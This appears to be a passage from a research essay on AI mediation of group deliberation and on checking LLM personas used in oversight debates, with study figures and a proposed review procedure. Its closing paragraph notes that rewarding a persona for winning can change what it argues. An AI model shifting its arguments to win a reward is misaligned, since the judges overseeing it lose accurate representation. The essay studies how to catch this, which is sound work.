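The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups, participants compared the machine's statements with those written by a member of their own group, whom the researchers had trained and offered a bonus. They preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals. In this comparison, neither they nor the machine received criticisms to work from.

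Participants preferred the statement revised using their criticisms to the original 64% to 68% of the time. In a separate test, they ranked statements that used their criticisms above ones that didn't, so they weren't just favouring the later version. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, measured by where each text fell between the two sides.

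Critics object that a statement everyone accepts may not resolve anything. A housing group might unanimously endorse "The council should protect tenants while encouraging new homes" and still disagree about rent control. Flechtner argues that high rankings show the machine can find acceptable wording, but not that participants worked through one another's reasons. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) similarly concludes from other critics' arguments that participants must also be able to trace, contest and change how a statement represents them.

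In the experiments, people came to agree on more than wording. Participants rated their position on the issue itself, for example whether taxes are too high, before and after the discussions. The majority's average margin over the minority grew by about eight percentage points, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read one another's opinions did not converge. But opinions shifted more often towards the majority than towards the minority, and the results don't show whether good reasons changed people's minds. Measuring the DRI before and after the discussions would help to establish whether they did.

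Tessler and colleagues also reply that people may endorse a statement as a fair record of a "settled disagreement". If so, it would be better to state the disagreement openly. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests that the output say what a group agrees on and what it doesn't. A council would learn more from "We agree that lodgers need protection, but we disagree on whether rent control is worth having fewer new homes" than from a sentence that leaves out the dispute.

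### A checking procedure for an oversight debate

Suppose an AI has drafted the council's housing plan, and simulated lodgers, tenants and landlords will criticise it before a judge. The council could borrow from these systems to check each persona. For the lodgers, it could take five steps:

1. Ask 12 real lodgers to spend five minutes writing what they think of the plan, before they see any generated text.
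2. Have two readers compare these statements with the persona's arguments, and add to the debate whatever the persona missed.
3. Show the persona's arguments to the lodgers, who can correct, dispute or endorse them.
4. Label every argument as written by a lodger, generated, or generated and then corrected by lodgers, with no invented name or life story.
5. Give the judge each distinct argument once, without revealing how many simulated speakers made or supported it.

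The times below assume that the persona makes 20 arguments, that comparing one argument with one statement takes 15 seconds, and that reviewing an argument takes a minute.

| Step | Evidence so far | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Real statements | Participants wrote opinions this quickly for the Habermas Machine | 1 hour |
| Comparison | Readers have checked personas against source texts | 2 hours |
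| Review by the group | Criticism improved the Habermas Machine's statements | 4 hours |
| Labels | Tests on AI agents, but not on human judges | Minutes |
| No counts | None from these studies | Under an hour, to merge duplicates |

None of these studies tested the whole procedure, or tested any of its steps in a debate before a judge. The procedure takes seven to eight hours for each group, plus recruitment time.

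Readers in the comparison step can find gaps in a persona but can't prove that it has none. For *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025), four people compared 210 generated personas with the online posts behind them and judged 208 faithful. This shows that a persona can match its source, but not that it would argue as the writer would. Twelve lodgers will also miss some arguments. If one lodger in ten would raise a particular argument, there is a 28% chance (0.9¹²) that none of the twelve will. To find unusual views, the council could ask lodgers whether they think most others disagree with them, a question that *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) used to identify minority opinions.

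The value of a review depends on who does it. In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked ten caregivers and professionals, but no one with Down syndrome, to assess personas of people with the condition. Caregivers can recognise a stereotype, such as constant cheerfulness, but their interests may differ from those of the person they care for. Wu and colleagues also built software to flag stereotypes, which could save reviewers time, but its near-perfect score on Down syndrome stereotypes comes from only 34 examples.

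Reviewers should be able to correct an argument but not suppress it. If the lodgers reject a generated argument, the judge can still hear it, with a note that they rejected it, because an unwelcome point may be true. Twelve lodgers also can't authorize a persona to speak for all lodgers. Luo and colleagues would also want the lodgers to help choose the questions and viewpoints, and would not let whoever commissioned the simulation control the checks. By the same reasoning, the company whose AI wrote the plan shouldn't choose the reviewers.

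Labels take little time to add but may have drawbacks. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation that AI would help to run, especially if they were sceptical about AI. A judge might likewise dismiss a good argument because a model wrote it. In the Korean experiment, the stated source of an argument changed how many AI agents it persuaded. But without labels, a judge could mistake an invented eviction for a real one.

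Removing the counts keeps a judge from treating six copies of one model's opinion as six opinions. Merging duplicates also matters, because a judge who reads the same objection six times could still count the copies. The person merging them needs to be careful with objections that look alike but may need different remedies, such as "tenants could lose their homes" and "lodgers could lose their homes". If the council wants to know how many lodgers oppose the plan, it has to survey them.

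Each group can reasonably spend seven or eight hours on a plan that affects a whole city, but not on each of the thousands of debates needed to train a model. Developers could instead have each group review arguments that will be reused across many debates, then check a random sample of debates for new arguments. The sampling would have to continue throughout training, because rewarding a persona for winning can change what it argues.
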